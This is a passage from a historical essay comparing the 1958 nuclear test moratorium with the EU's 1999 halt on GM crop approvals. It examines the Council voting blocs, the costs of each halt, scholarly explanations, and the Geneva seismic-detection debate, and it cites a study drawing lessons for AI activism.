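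The records are much weaker evidence that the protest organisations had an effect. Dulles said he feared the opinion of governments, and in these discussions he never mentioned SANE, CND or Linus Pauling. Campaigners may have influenced those governments, especially in Japan, where no cabinet could easily ignore a petition signed by a third of the population. But the contamination of the *Lucky Dragon*'s catch would have angered Japanese voters even without a campaign, and American minutes cannot show how much of the pressure on Japan's government came from each.

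Public opinion wasn't enough by itself either. Dulles made much the same argument in March and lost. By August the Soviet Union had stopped testing, which made refusal look worse. The Pacific tests were almost over, Congress had cleared the way for a bargain with Britain, Killian's scientists had argued that a halt would favour the United States, and Strauss no longer ran the AEC. All these changes made a halt easier to accept, so the documents cannot show which was decisive. Greene's emphasis on scientific advice fits the change between March and August well, but Bethe's report was finished within days of the March meeting, and Eisenhower still took five months to act.

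The experts' findings seem to have affected the date of the offer more than the decision itself, because when the conference had hardly begun, Eisenhower already expected to have to decide soon. Agreeing to hold the conference was probably the larger step toward a halt. Quarles, who had opposed a halt in March, accepted in August that the talks had made it hard to refuse.

The campaign over fallout does not explain why the halt included underground tests. McCone's plan would have reduced fallout while letting the weapons laboratories keep working. Killian told Herter that the plan suited a government that wanted to keep developing weapons while partly meeting public concern. The State Department rejected it because it wanted inspectors in the Soviet Union, a freeze on Soviet weapons and an answer to Khrushchev, who had already stopped all Soviet tests. Pauling and many other campaigners had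 also asked for an end to all tests, but officials did not cite that demand as their reason in these discussions.

American and British papers cannot establish why Khrushchev stopped testing in March, so they are a poor test of Evangelista's argument. Soviet scientists, including Andrei Sakharov, had appealed for a halt. If they influenced the March decision, they still did not prevent new tests in the autumn. Khrushchev announced the halt between a Soviet test series and an American one, which suggests that he was also trying to embarrass Washington. That could work only because people in many countries already disliked the tests, and campaigners had spent four years encouraging them to say so.

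## Getting GM approvals stopped: the ministers' declarations of June 1999

The nuclear halt required three governments to stop testing together. Halting GM approvals took less agreement, because opponents only had to withhold enough votes in the Council and hope that the Commission would not act alone.

### From an objection to a decision

Under Directive 90/220 a single national authority could send an application to the European level by objecting to it, provided that it gave reasons. The text that the Council of the European Communities adopted in 1990 laid down what happened next:

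1. The Commission put a draft decision to a committee of officials from the member states. A Commission official chaired the committee and could set its deadline, but had no vote.
2. The officials voted with the same weights as ministers in the Council. If a qualified majority supported the draft, the Commission adopted it.
3. If the committee opposed the draft or reached no opinion, the Commission had to send a proposal to the Council "without delay".
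4. Ministers had three months to act on the proposal by qualified majority.
5. If they had not acted by then, the Commission had to adopt the proposal itself.
6. The national authority that had first handled the application issued the written consent, and the company could sell the product throughout the EU.

These rules formally favoured approval, because a product would be approved if ministers remained deadlocked for three months. The Commission had relied on this in January 1997 to approve Ciba-Geigy's insect-resistant maize, which most governments had declined to support.

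But the directive set no deadline for the Commission's first draft, so an application could wait indefinitely before the committee saw it. The last step also depended on a national authority, and France had already refused to give its consent for two kinds of oilseed rape that the EU had approved.

### The Environment Council of 24–25 June 1999

By June 1999 the EU had gone eight months without a new approval. When environment ministers met in Luxembourg that month to discuss revising the directive, Greece called for a temporary ban on new GM crops and seeds until the revision was complete. According to an answer in Hansard by Michael Meacher, the British environment minister, the Council's lawyers advised that ministers could not suspend the existing directive, and the Commission agreed. The lawyers saw limited scope in a treaty article that let a country depart from common rules to deal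 with a specific environmental problem. That might have helped individual governments, but it could not produce a halt across the EU.

The ministers who wanted a halt therefore declared how they would use the powers they already had. Benedikt Haerlin of Greenpeace told the environmental news service edie that the ministers had argued over the details until five in the morning.

The ministers produced two statements, and eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), from the papers of the Danish parliament, reproduces both. In the first, Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg asked the Commission for full draft rules on labelling and traceability (keeping records that let authorities follow a GMO from farm to shop). The five governments said that until the EU had such rules, they would take steps to "have any new authorisations for growing and placing on the market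 ...", using "the powers vested in them". They worded this carefully because no group of governments had the power to suspend EU approvals outright.

The five governments said the EU needed a tighter system, particularly for assessing risk, and that it had to "restore public and market confidence". They did not claim that any approved crop had caused harm.

Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden signed the second statement. They promised "a thoroughly precautionary approach" to applications, and said they would authorise nothing until it was shown to have "no adverse effect on the environment and human health". Taken literally, this condition was harder to meet than the first group's, because the EU could pass a labelling law but nobody can prove that a crop will never do harm. In practice it committed the six governments to less, since each could decide for itself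 when the evidence was good enough. They also promised to apply the principles of the revised directive at once, but only "to the extent legally possible".

The Danish copy lists Spain as a seventh signatory of the second statement. Edie's report does not, and Haerlin named Spain, Britain, Portugal and Ireland as the countries that had signed neither statement. Spain may have added its name after the meeting.

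Even people close to the meeting were unsure whether it had created a moratorium. Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999) reported that Jürgen Trittin, the German environment minister, called it a de facto moratorium but added that "legally-speaking we cannot call it that". He also said that all the delegations opposed new approvals under the existing rules. That overstated the agreement, because Britain had not supported a suspension. Meacher told Parliament that the government preferred a quick revision of the directive to "a moratorium of doubtful legality", and that the safeguard clause already let a country act if evidence of harm emerged.

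Officials and campaigners expected a short halt. Sources close to the Council told edie that new approvals were very unlikely until a new directive came into force, in about two years, and Haerlin predicted eighteen months to two years. Almost five years passed before the next approval.

At the same meeting, ministers reached political agreement on the revised directive. According to Meacher's later answer in Hansard, approvals would last up to ten years, companies would have to monitor their products after they went on sale, and member states would have more say in the committee that handled objections. France, Ireland and Italy abstained.

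This was awkward for France and Italy, which had refused to allow approvals until the rules were stricter and then failed to vote for stricter rules. They may have thought the revision too weak. A commissioner complained of hypocrisy after the meeting, according to the EU's research news service, CORDIS, in *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy*.

### Thirty votes out of 87

The EU treaty gave more populous countries more votes, though less than in proportion to their population. In 1999 the fifteen members had a total of 87 votes. A qualified majority was 62, so any group with 26 votes could prevent one.

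| Position in June 1999 | Governments and their votes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend approvals until labelling and traceability rules exist | France 10, Italy 10, Greece 5, Denmark 3, Luxembourg 2 | 30 |
| Take a "thoroughly precautionary approach" | Germany 10, Belgium 5, Netherlands 5, Austria 4, Sweden 4, Finland 3 | 31 |
| Second statement according to the Danish copy, neither according to edie | Spain 8 | 8 |
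| Neither statement | Britain 10, Portugal 5, Ireland 3 | 18 |

Approval required a qualified majority of 62 votes in favour. If the five governments in the first group withheld their 30 votes, at most 57 remained, five too few. Abstaining therefore had the same effect as voting against a product.

The group had only four votes to spare. If either France or Italy had withdrawn, the group would have had 20 votes and could not have blocked anything alone. Without Greece it would have had 25, one too few. It could have lost Denmark or Luxembourg and still had enough votes to block, but not both.

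In practice the block was safer than this, because other governments were likely to help. Austria, which had four votes, had banned an approved maize in 1997. If all the governments in the second group had also withheld support, no product could have received more than 26 votes. But they had not promised to, and a company with good safety data might have persuaded some of them.

The vote on the revised directive was also close. The three governments that abstained had 23 votes, so if all the others voted in favour, the revision had 64, two more than it needed. An abstention by Denmark or Greece would have blocked it, so the governments that could stop approvals could also stop the law meant to restart them.

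### Why the Commission did not approve products alone

If ministers deadlocked, the directive required the Commission to adopt its own proposal. The Commission could have tried to do so in 1999, but it approved no new GMO in this way until May 2004.

The EU denied at the WTO that there was a moratorium, so it never explained why the Commission waited. The WTO panel did not settle how much of the blame belonged to the Commission. The Commission's motives therefore have to be inferred from its circumstances.

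One likely reason is that forcing approvals through had not worked. The Commission had not found enough votes to overturn the national restrictions on the Ciba-Geigy maize. Another approval against the wishes of the same governments would probably have led to more bans. Companies would have gained little, and the Commission would have looked powerless again.

The Commission also needed these governments' votes for the revised directive, which it had proposed and which still had to pass the European Parliament and return to the Council. With only two votes to spare, it could not risk angering Denmark or Greece by approving a product that they had just promised to oppose.

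The Commission was also in a poor position to overrule elected ministers. All the commissioners had resigned in March 1999 after a report on fraud and mismanagement, and were serving as caretakers until their successors took over in September. The BSE crisis had already damaged the Commission's reputation on food safety. Grace Skogstad's *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* links a "systemic crisis" in the EU to the growing authority of the coalition against GMOs, which argued that such novel and risky products called for more transparency, accountability and public participation. On this view, approving a product over the objections of elected governments would have confirmed broader criticisms of how the EU made decisions.

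At world trade talks in Seattle that December, the new Commission agreed to a working group on biotechnology, which the United States wanted. All 15 governments rebuked it for the concession, as Anthony Boadle reported for Reuters, and environmental groups accused it of caving in to Washington. The rebuke came too late to explain the Commission's restraint in June, but it gave the new commissioners a reason to continue it, because governments that objected this strongly to a working group would probably have objected much more to an approval.

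In Luxembourg the Commission had agreed with the Council's lawyers that a moratorium would be unlawful. It seems to have opposed a formal halt but accepted one in practice, because delay did it less harm than a confrontation would have.

### Protest, voting rules and business interests

Most scholars of the subject have tried to explain why Europe restricted GM crops while the United States did not. Thomas Bernauer and Erika Meins give three causes in *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (2003). Public outrage made it easier for campaign groups to organise, and the EU's several levels of government suited those groups. The companies that might have defended GM crops were divided, partly by the campaigns and partly by differences in the industry's structure. In the United States, seed companies, farmers and food manufacturers stayed united, the public was less angry, and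 campaigners were largely shut out of a more centralised system.

In the United States, by contrast, three federal agencies approved most industry requests through fairly informal notifications, with very little government assessment of risk before a product went on sale, according to Bernauer's *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (2003). More than 50 GM varieties were on the American market by the early 2000s. No group of state governors could hold up a national approval as five ministers could in Europe. An equally angry American public would have had to win over the agencies, Congress or the courts.

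However, comparing two cases cannot show how much each cause contributed, because Europe and the United States differed in all of them. Bernauer also dates the divergence to the end of the 1980s, well before the mass campaign. Europe already had a separate law for GMOs in 1990, when few Europeans had heard of them. Protest cannot have caused that early difference, though it may have turned a strict system into one that approved nothing.

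Comparing countries within the EU avoids part of this problem, because they all worked under the same directive. Britain signed neither statement despite an intense campaign there, so protest was not enough without a government willing to act on it. Having Green ministers does not explain very well which governments were willing. Greens ran the environment ministries of France and Italy, which signed the stronger statement, but also those of Germany and Finland, which signed the weaker one. Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg signed the stronger statement without a Green minister.

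Rachel Schurman and William Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), give activists more of the credit. They stress how campaigners exploited the structure of the food industry, in which a few large supermarket chains competed for the trust of the same shoppers. Their account explains very well why GM ingredients disappeared from British shelves, but it is less useful for explaining the ministers' votes. Britain had the most dramatic supermarket withdrawals, yet its government still opposed a moratorium.

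Mark Pollack and Gregory Shaffer, in *When Cooperation Fails* (2009), explain the halt by a combination of interests, institutions, culture and the accident of food scares such as BSE. Yves Tiberghien, in *Competitive Governance and the Quest for Legitimacy in the EU* (2009), argues that national governments and EU institutions competed to show that they were responding to the public at a time when many people doubted the EU's right to decide such questions. His account fits the Commission's behaviour particularly well. But governments could compete in this way only because the public was already hostile to GM products, so the campaign still helps explain the halt.

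Some economists explain Europe's resistance to GM crops mainly by business interests. Kym Anderson and Lee Ann Jackson, in *Why Are US and EU Policies Toward GMOs So Different?* (2003), argue that European farmers could benefit from strict rules, because their overseas competitors stood to gain more from GM crops. Gregory Graff and David Zilberman, in *Explaining Europe's Resistance to Agricultural Biotechnology* (2004), point to European chemical companies, which sold many of the pesticides that GM crops threatened to replace and so had less reason than Monsanto to fight for approvals.

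These interests may have weakened resistance to the halt, but they are unlikely to have been its main cause. European companies were also waiting for approvals. The halt left Monsanto's soybean on the market because the EU had approved it in 1996, and a policy designed to protect farmers from foreign competition would hardly have allowed such a large import to continue. Business interests also do not explain the timing very well, since European farmers and pesticide makers had much the same interests in 1996, when the EU was still approving GM crops.

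Charlie Harrison comes to a similar conclusion in *Go Mobilize* (2023), which studies the GM protests to draw lessons for protests against AI. He rejects the idea of an "unholy alliance" between environmentalists and protectionists, and thinks campaigners overcame business interests that opposed them. He also gives great weight to decentralised decision-making. National governments could set their own rules, and stricter governments could block looser rules at EU level.

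The campaign's effect is easier to see in the halt than in the stricter laws. The Commission had proposed revising the directive more than a year before the Luxembourg meeting, so tighter rules were probably coming anyway. Normally the EU would have kept approving products under the old rules until the new ones took effect, which is roughly what Britain wanted. For the EU to stop approvals in the meantime, several governments had to think that even one more would hurt them politically. BSE and the unlabelled soya shipments would have caused some of that fear without any campaign. But the Austrian petition, the French court case and the constant publicity made GM approvals a national political issue in countries where they might otherwise have been left to officials.

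### Harrison's estimate of 30 to 50 points

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimates that protest raised the probability of the European moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. Harrison explains that this range is the moratorium's probability with protests minus its probability without them.

The article contains no calculation, so the range is his judgement after reading the history. He compared several technologies and spent only two to four hours on most of them. The GM estimate is better supported, because for the longer study he spent 70 to 80 hours on the literature and surveyed six historians. He discloses that he had taken part in AI protests and says he tried to limit the effect on his work.

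Harrison's estimate of 30 to 50 percentage points for the GM halt is among his highest. He gives protest 10 to 30 points for Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power and 5 to 15 for Kazakhstan's decision to give up its nuclear weapons. Even so, the GM estimate allows for a large role for other causes. If the halt was 90 per cent likely with the protests, for example, it would still have been 40 to 60 per cent likely without them. If it was only 60 per cent likely with them, it would have been 10 to 30 per cent likely without them. Harrison does not say which of these is closer to his view.

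His estimate also depends on how protest and the halt are defined. He includes public advocacy as well as demonstrations, so Greenpeace's press work counts along with its ship protests. A narrower definition of protest would make the effect smaller. Without a campaign, a short pause while ministers revised the directive was much more likely than a halt of more than five years, so the protests could have had little effect on whether approvals paused but a large effect on how long the halt lasted.

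## What each halt cost those who stopped

A sceptic could argue that governments give up a technology only when they lose little by doing so, and that campaigns affect little more than the timing. American officials spent much of 1958 arguing about what they would lose by halting nuclear tests, so their papers allow a fair check of this claim. The evidence on the European halt comes mostly from surveys and trade estimates, often from people with an interest in the answer.

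### The explosions of 1958

The three powers set off more nuclear explosions in 1958 than in any earlier year.

| | Tests in 1958 | When |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 77 | 35 in the Pacific from April to August, 37 in Nevada before 31 October, 5 others |
| Soviet Union | 34 | 13 by 22 March, 19 from 30 September to 25 October, 2 in November |
| Britain | 5 | 1 in April, 4 in August and September |

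Counting two March explosions with almost no yield would raise the Soviet figure to 36. NukeWorker's *Hardtack I*, a page on a website for people in the nuclear industry, puts the American total at 77, more than the three previous record years combined. Meade (2022), in *Hardtack I*, a short history from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, accounts for 72 of these. The other five were three rocket shots over the South Atlantic and two small tests in Nevada early in the year.

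By 26 July the AEC had publicly acknowledged only 14 Pacific tests, while the Soviet news agency, Tass, claimed 32, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* (1958). Meade lists 31 up to that date, close to Tass's figure. Anyone who relied on the official announcements would have underestimated how much the United States had learned before it stopped testing.

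Hardtack, the Pacific series, was partly a preparation for the halt. AEC officials feared that a long moratorium would hold back their work, and Meade writes that Eisenhower reluctantly allowed 35 tests, hoping they would provide enough data to continue developing weapons. Two 3.8-megaton tests took place high above Johnston Island to help with missile defence. The 37 Nevada tests followed. When the AEC discussed adding tests to the programme, Willard Libby asked his colleagues not to record his approval, because the laboratories had not yet analysed all their existing data. Libby had wanted testing to continue, so his objection suggests that the laboratories could do without new explosions for a while.

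The Soviet Union also tested important warheads that autumn before it stopped. Its 19 tests in 26 days included two of nearly 3 megatons for the R-7, the first Soviet intercontinental missile, and others for a submarine missile. Western estimates still put it behind in small weapons.

### Britain's agreement with the United States

Britain had the most to lose from stopping early. Its hydrogen bomb first worked as intended in November 1957, and five more tests in 1958 could not give it anything like the American range of designs. Dulles (1958), in *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower*, enclosed a record of an April meeting at which he explained that Britain felt unable to give up testing unless it could have American results.

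Congress changed the law to allow this, and on 3 July the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation for defence. Congress had 30 days to veto the agreement but did not, and it took effect on 4 August. It allowed the two countries to exchange weapons information and let Britain buy a complete submarine reactor with ten years' fuel. Macmillan called it "the Great Prize". At a meeting that month, according to the Office of the Historian, Dulles said the change in the law had made Britain willing to accept a new policy on testing.

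With American designs available, Britain probably lost less by stopping than it would have by continuing to test alone. But it became increasingly dependent on the United States, first for designs and later for missiles as well. The agreement was only partly compensation for the halt. Macmillan had asked Eisenhower to pool the two countries' resources in October 1957, just after Sputnik, and would have wanted American help even if nobody had proposed a moratorium.

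### What the Pentagon and the AEC expected to lose

In March 1958 Donald Quarles sent the Pentagon's objections to the scientists studying a halt, and Lay (1958), in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, circulated them to the National Security Council. Quarles listed five kinds of work that a halt would end or severely limit:

- research on explosions at very high altitude, which missile defence required;
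- a second generation of long-range missiles, cheaper and quicker to launch;
- economical warheads for mobile ground forces and air defence;
- "clean" weapons of low and medium yield;
- weapons with better protection against accidental explosion.

Quarles did not accept that America's lead made it safe to stop testing. He expected the Soviet Union to catch up eventually with or without tests, since both countries would approach the same physical limits. He also thought the two countries needed different weapons, and the State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, the study led by Hans Bethe, reached the same conclusion. Soviet missiles could carry heavier warheads, while American submarine missiles had to fly twice as far to reach comparable targets and so needed lighter ones. The United States also wanted small battlefield weapons to offset the larger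 armies of the Soviet Union and its allies.

The Joint Chiefs thought that even a completely successful Hardtack test series would leave much to do. In *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy*, Twining warned the defense secretary that stopping tests in the foreseeable future would halt research "far short" of what the forces needed.

Eisenhower's science office disagreed. *Memorandum From Keeny to Goodpaster* forwarded a paper from that summer which held that Hardtack had "met essentially all important military requirements". The paper argued that missile defence depended more on electronics than on better warheads, and that more accurate guidance would improve offensive missiles more than greater explosive power. Where the army lacked small clean bombs, it argued, conventional weapons or ordinary nuclear ones exploded in the air could be used instead. The paper was a list of arguments for stopping,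 so its verdict on Hardtack is not neutral, but later history supports its point about missile defence. The Kennedy administration decided against deploying Nike-Zeus largely because the system's radars could not cope with decoys and many warheads arriving at once, a problem that more warhead tests would not have solved.

Some of the military losses were financial. According to the State Department report, American designers could already make smaller weapons by using more uranium or plutonium, and further tests would have made those weapons cheaper. Bethe's group, which included officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and the AEC, could not agree whether stopping tests would leave the United States better or worse off militarily.

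### Weapons production during the halt

American factories kept building nuclear warheads while testing was halted. Figures that the US government declassified in the 1990s show that the stockpile tripled, from about 7,300 warheads in 1958 to about 22,200 in 1961.

The Joint Chiefs cared a great deal about keeping production going. In another memorandum to the defense secretary, Twining called a stop to production an equal and "more immediate" disadvantage, because the existing weapons would gradually deteriorate. Goodpaster noted a discussion of a more powerful missile weapon that the Pentagon wanted. Eisenhower told McCone to build and stockpile it, but did not think it a good moment for a large test in the Pacific. The Pentagon's representatives said they could do without the weapon. The test halt therefore delayed design improvements but allowed the United States to build thousands of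 weapons to existing designs.

### A cost that grew with time

On 31 October 1958 the American laboratories had two large series of tests to analyse, so a pause did them little immediate harm. They worried mainly about staff. The State Department report predicted that scientists who thought the halt temporary would build up ideas to test later, but that the weapons groups would "deteriorate rapidly" if their members came to think it permanent. In August Dulles preferred a 24-month suspension to a 36-month one because it would help keep people in the laboratories, according to the Office of the Historian, and McCone wanted an even shorter one.

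Eisenhower's initial offer was for one year, renewable. The halt did little harm at first because more tests could still be expected, but the harm grew with each extension. TIME reported that in 1959 Eisenhower overruled the Pentagon and the AEC to extend the halt by two months, although it was seriously hindering work on compact weapons with less fallout. The United States also gave up some of its ability to resume testing. Meade records that the country kept its Pacific test site ready for a short time and then closed it.

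### What European shoppers and farmers gave up

European shoppers lost almost nothing when GM approvals stopped. Shops sold the same food as before, and companies could still import the GM soya that the EU had approved in 1996. Most of the products waiting for approval were crops that resisted weedkillers or insects, which were expected to save farmers money but not to improve the food. An earlier GM product, the tomato purée of 1996, did benefit shoppers, who got a bigger tin for the same price. Supermarkets withdrew it in response to their customers, though the halt did not require them to.

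Farmers had more to lose. In Spain they could still plant an insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved before the halt, and they grew about 25,000 hectares of it a year. *First Impact of Biotechnology in the EU* (Matty Demont and Eric Tollens, 2004) estimates that this maize brought a total gain of €15.5 million from 1998 to 2003, with two-thirds going to farmers. Farmers elsewhere with the same pest might have gained too, but these sums are small for European agriculture.

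In *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet* (2004), Demont, Wesseler and Tollens made a larger estimate. They estimated that Europe gave up benefits of about €169 million a year by not approving weedkiller-resistant sugar beet. They also allowed for the value of waiting when a decision might do permanent damage, and calculated that the halt was justified if the average household valued the possible irreversible harm at about €1 a year or more.

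Even this may overstate the loss, because growers would have needed buyers for the sugar. American farmers were allowed to grow GM beet from the late 1990s but did not plant it widely until 2008, because food companies did not want it. European buyers would very probably not have been more willing to take it after 1999.

### American maize exports

The best-known cost fell on American farmers. The US maize industry estimated that it lost about $300 million a year in sales to the EU, and this estimate became part of the case for the WTO complaint.

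American farmers grew some GM maize varieties that the EU had approved and others that it had not, and grain merchants mixed the harvests together. One unapproved variety was enough to make a whole cargo illegal in Europe. Most American maize sales to Europe therefore ended early in the halt, and prolonging it mainly kept them from resuming. Argentina also grew GM maize but kept selling to Europe because it let its farmers grow only EU-approved varieties. American growers could have protected their sales by doing the same or by keeping approved and unapproved harvests separate, though either would have cost them money.

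The $300 million also measures lost sales to only one market, and farmers lost less income than that because they could sell much of the grain elsewhere. The United States exported roughly $5 billion of maize a year at the time, so the lost sales equalled about 6 per cent of its maize exports. This was a serious grievance for a well-organised industry, but it did not threaten American agriculture.

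### Research projects and field trials

The halt probably did more lasting damage to European plant research. Karine Lheureux and colleagues surveyed companies and institutes for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. Their *Review of GMOs under Research and Development and in the Pipeline in Europe* (2003) reported that 39 per cent of respondents, and 61 per cent of private companies, had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years.

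Field trials fell too, from a reported 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, a drop of 79 per cent. The Joint Research Centre, which kept the register of trial applications, reported a similar fall of 76 per cent since 1998.

The halt explains only part of this. National authorities could still permit trials, but activists were destroying them and supermarkets had told suppliers they did not want GM products. Companies in the survey gave both unclear legal requirements and an uncertain market as reasons for cancelling projects, though they had an interest in blaming regulation. Still, a company has little reason to spend years testing a crop it may never be allowed to sell, and because the halt had no end date, that problem got worse every year.

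Approvals could resume with one decision, but research did not return with them, because a research group takes years to rebuild. In July 2004, two months after the halt ended, the Swiss company Syngenta announced that it would move its GM research from Britain to the United States.

### Who paid, and who could object

The people who expected to lose most from each halt had little formal power to prevent it. The Joint Chiefs and the AEC argued repeatedly with Eisenhower, but he made the decision. Strauss had blocked a halt in March with the Pentagon's help, so they did have influence while the president was undecided.

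American maize growers had no vote in Europe and had to persuade their own government to bring a trade case, which took years. The seed companies were based in several countries, and not all of their home governments supported them. France had companies and researchers working on GM crops, yet its ministers voted with opponents of the technology. European shoppers could vote, but the halt cost them so little that they had no reason to use their votes against it.

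Britain, the important exception, could have kept testing, which would have added fallout and given Moscow a reason to resume. American officials could not order it to stop, so they offered Macmillan something he badly wanted in return for his agreement. This is the clearest case in either halt of a government compensating someone who could have refused.

### The case that restraint was costly

Officials told Eisenhower plainly that a halt would hurt, which is a difficulty for the sceptic's claim. "We do lose militarily in a test cessation," Quarles said at the August meeting, according to the Office of the Historian's record. Dulles did not dispute the loss but feared isolation more, so he was recommending a real sacrifice.

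At least one loss was serious. Designers found a safety problem in the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. They could not test a new design during the moratorium, so they added a mechanical device to prevent an accidental explosion. Chuck Hansen, a historian of American nuclear weapons, has described how part of this device corroded, and by the mid-1960s engineers feared that many of the warheads would not explode. Quarles had listed better protection against accidents among the work that a halt would damage, but few people outside the weapons programme could have known how much it would matter.

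This evidence shows that stopping had drawbacks, but Eisenhower's government worked hard to limit them before the halt began. It finished the Hardtack tests, added the Nevada series, satisfied Britain, kept the weapons factories open and promised only a one-year halt.

The Eisenhower administration also rejected restraints that would have required greater sacrifices. The April record that Dulles sent to Eisenhower shows that officials considered a ban on missile tests as part of keeping outer space peaceful. They dropped the idea because Killian's studies indicated that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles and might be left with a working force while the United States had none. They also considered shutting the plants that made nuclear material, but Britain strongly resisted because its nuclear power stations depended on such plants. Dulles concluded that the government could really act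 only on nuclear testing, where his scientific advisers thought the United States was ahead.

European campaigners also got the less expensive part of what they had asked for. Austria's petition had demanded no GM food at all, but ministers left approved soya on the market. Removing it would have raised costs for food manufacturers and livestock farmers across Europe. Ministers instead stopped products that few Europeans were using yet.

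Governments also needed a reason to stop, and in both cases fear of public hostility was part of it. Having little to lose was not enough. Robert Murphy's 1956 plan for a one-year pause would have disrupted almost nothing, and Eisenhower still did not adopt it. British shoppers would have lost no more than French ones from a halt to GM approvals, but the British government opposed it.

The two halts suggest that what governments stood to lose limited what they agreed to stop and when, though two successful cases cannot prove that governments never accept a halt with large losses. Eisenhower accepted a real military loss, but only after his laboratories had most of the data they wanted, and he left most of the loss dependent on how long the halt lasted.

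## Keeping the test halt in place without a treaty, 1958–1961

By the second week of the moratorium, Soviet tests in early November 1958 had released Eisenhower from his promise to observe it. The three governments had signed nothing. For most of the next three years, each held back mainly because treaty talks were continuing in Geneva and whoever tested first would be blamed for ruining them.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in December 1958 that officials in Washington hoped to agree on an inspection system by October 1959 and install it a year later. The officials conceded that the West would find it extremely difficult to resume testing after so long a pause.

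### The renewals of 1959

In 1959 Eisenhower extended the halt from the end of October to 31 December. The Geneva conference had adjourned until 12 October to await his meeting with Khrushchev, and he agreed with the State Department that the delegates would need more time after that. TIME reported that Britain extended its halt for the same two months, but *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history of the negotiations based partly on interviews with Eisenhower and his advisers, says that Britain promised not to test for as long as the talks lasted. The Soviet government then announced that it would not test until somebody else did. Eisenhower could either test first and be condemned for it or let the halt continue without the inspection he wanted.

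People who disliked the halt now said so openly. Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, called for new tests, perhaps underground. John McCone, the chairman of the AEC, said on television in November that he would accept an extension only on a "week-to-week basis", according to Papers Past's *U.S. A-Test Ban*. But at a cabinet-level meeting in December, Vice President Richard Nixon pointed out that Eisenhower could hardly announce new tests when he had just made a goodwill tour, expected a summit conference and planned to visit Russia.

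On 29 December Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, declared the United States "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but promised to give notice first. He set no new deadline, so the halt no longer needed renewing and would continue unless he decided to end it and said so publicly. He ordered no preparation of test sites, and officials told reporters that the statement was a bargaining manoeuvre.

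Sir Michael Wright, a British delegate in Geneva, thought the statement gave the Americans the worst of both worlds, since they did not test but let Moscow say that the West had spoken of testing first. The statement was clumsy as propaganda, but it spared Eisenhower another fight with McCone and the Pentagon every few months.

The presidential election of 1960 also helped keep the halt in place. Eisenhower had decided to announce the return to testing himself if Nixon won, so that Nixon would not have to take an unpopular step. But John F. Kennedy won narrowly after promising to try again for a treaty, and Eisenhower left the decision to him.

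### Telling explosions from earthquakes

The delegates in Geneva argued mostly about small underground tests, which could be mistaken for earthquakes. To tell the two apart, the experts of 1958 had relied on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outward on every side, while an earthquake pushes it outward on some sides and pulls it back on others, so instruments placed all around can in principle show which one occurred. The experts' full network would have had 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten on ships. Even with that network, they thought 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look the same as underground explosions of about five kilotons, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

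According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* from December 1959, Christian Herter, who had succeeded Dulles as secretary of state, explained that this estimate rested largely on one underground shot, the Rainier test in Nevada in 1957. After two larger underground tests in October 1958 provided more data, American seismologists concluded that they had overestimated Rainier's tremor. A five-kiloton explosion would therefore resemble a weaker earthquake than they had thought, and weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. The first movement of the ground also had to exceed background noise by a factor of three instead of two.

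A White House panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner worked out what this meant for the network by calculating how many earthquakes on land, worldwide, the posts could not distinguish from explosions.

| Estimate | 5 kilotons and above | 10 kilotons and above | 20 kilotons and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' report, August 1958 | 20–100 a year | not given | not given |
| Same network, new data | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
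| Same network with better equipment and methods | 300 | 40 | 15 |

The Americans presented the new data in Geneva on 5 January 1959, before the panel had finished. Semyon Tsarapkin, the chief Soviet delegate, accused them of trying to wreck the conference or to open the way for spying. He had some reason for suspicion, because the experts' report was the one thing both sides had agreed on, and the new data helped opponents of a test ban in Washington. The Western delegates replied that if they hid the data and it came out later, they could not defend themselves before Congress or Parliament.

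Part of the new estimate was wrong because the Air Force office that tracked foreign tests had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, as Burr and Montford explain. Soviet scientists were right to challenge the figures, but the office's work was so secret that American reviewers took several years to find the mistake.

### Muffling an explosion

Edward Teller thought a clever government could cheat on any test ban, and after the experts reported he asked colleagues to find out how. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, found the most convincing method. If a bomb explodes in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less of the energy turns into a tremor. Latter calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of about 300, making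 a ten-kiloton explosion look like one of about 33 tons.

A ten-kiloton explosion would need a spherical cavity 360 feet across and 3,000 feet underground. Robert Bacher, a physicist who reviewed the problem for the government in July 1959, estimated the cost at two to four million dollars. He doubted that anyone would dig such a hole, but he could not fault the theory. By March 1960, trials with conventional explosives had largely confirmed it.

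The government kept the idea secret until December 1959, partly to avoid teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat. Senators and scientists therefore spent most of that year arguing in public about earthquake statistics, while officials who knew about the cavity method worried more about it. The published summary of Berkner's findings said only that a tester could weaken the signal by a factor of "ten or more", which Jacobson and Stein call grossly misleading. In private, Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that a 100-kiloton test might produce the signal of a half-kiloton one. Eisenhower concluded that underground tests seemed impossible to control.

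No detection network could rule out every hidden test, so the disagreement in Washington was over how much risk to accept. Herter thought the system needed only to make a potential violator fear getting caught. When he said so in March 1959, McCone objected that this was a "new concept". Two officials who had worked on the negotiations answered that the government had never expected perfect detection.

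### Three inspections or twenty

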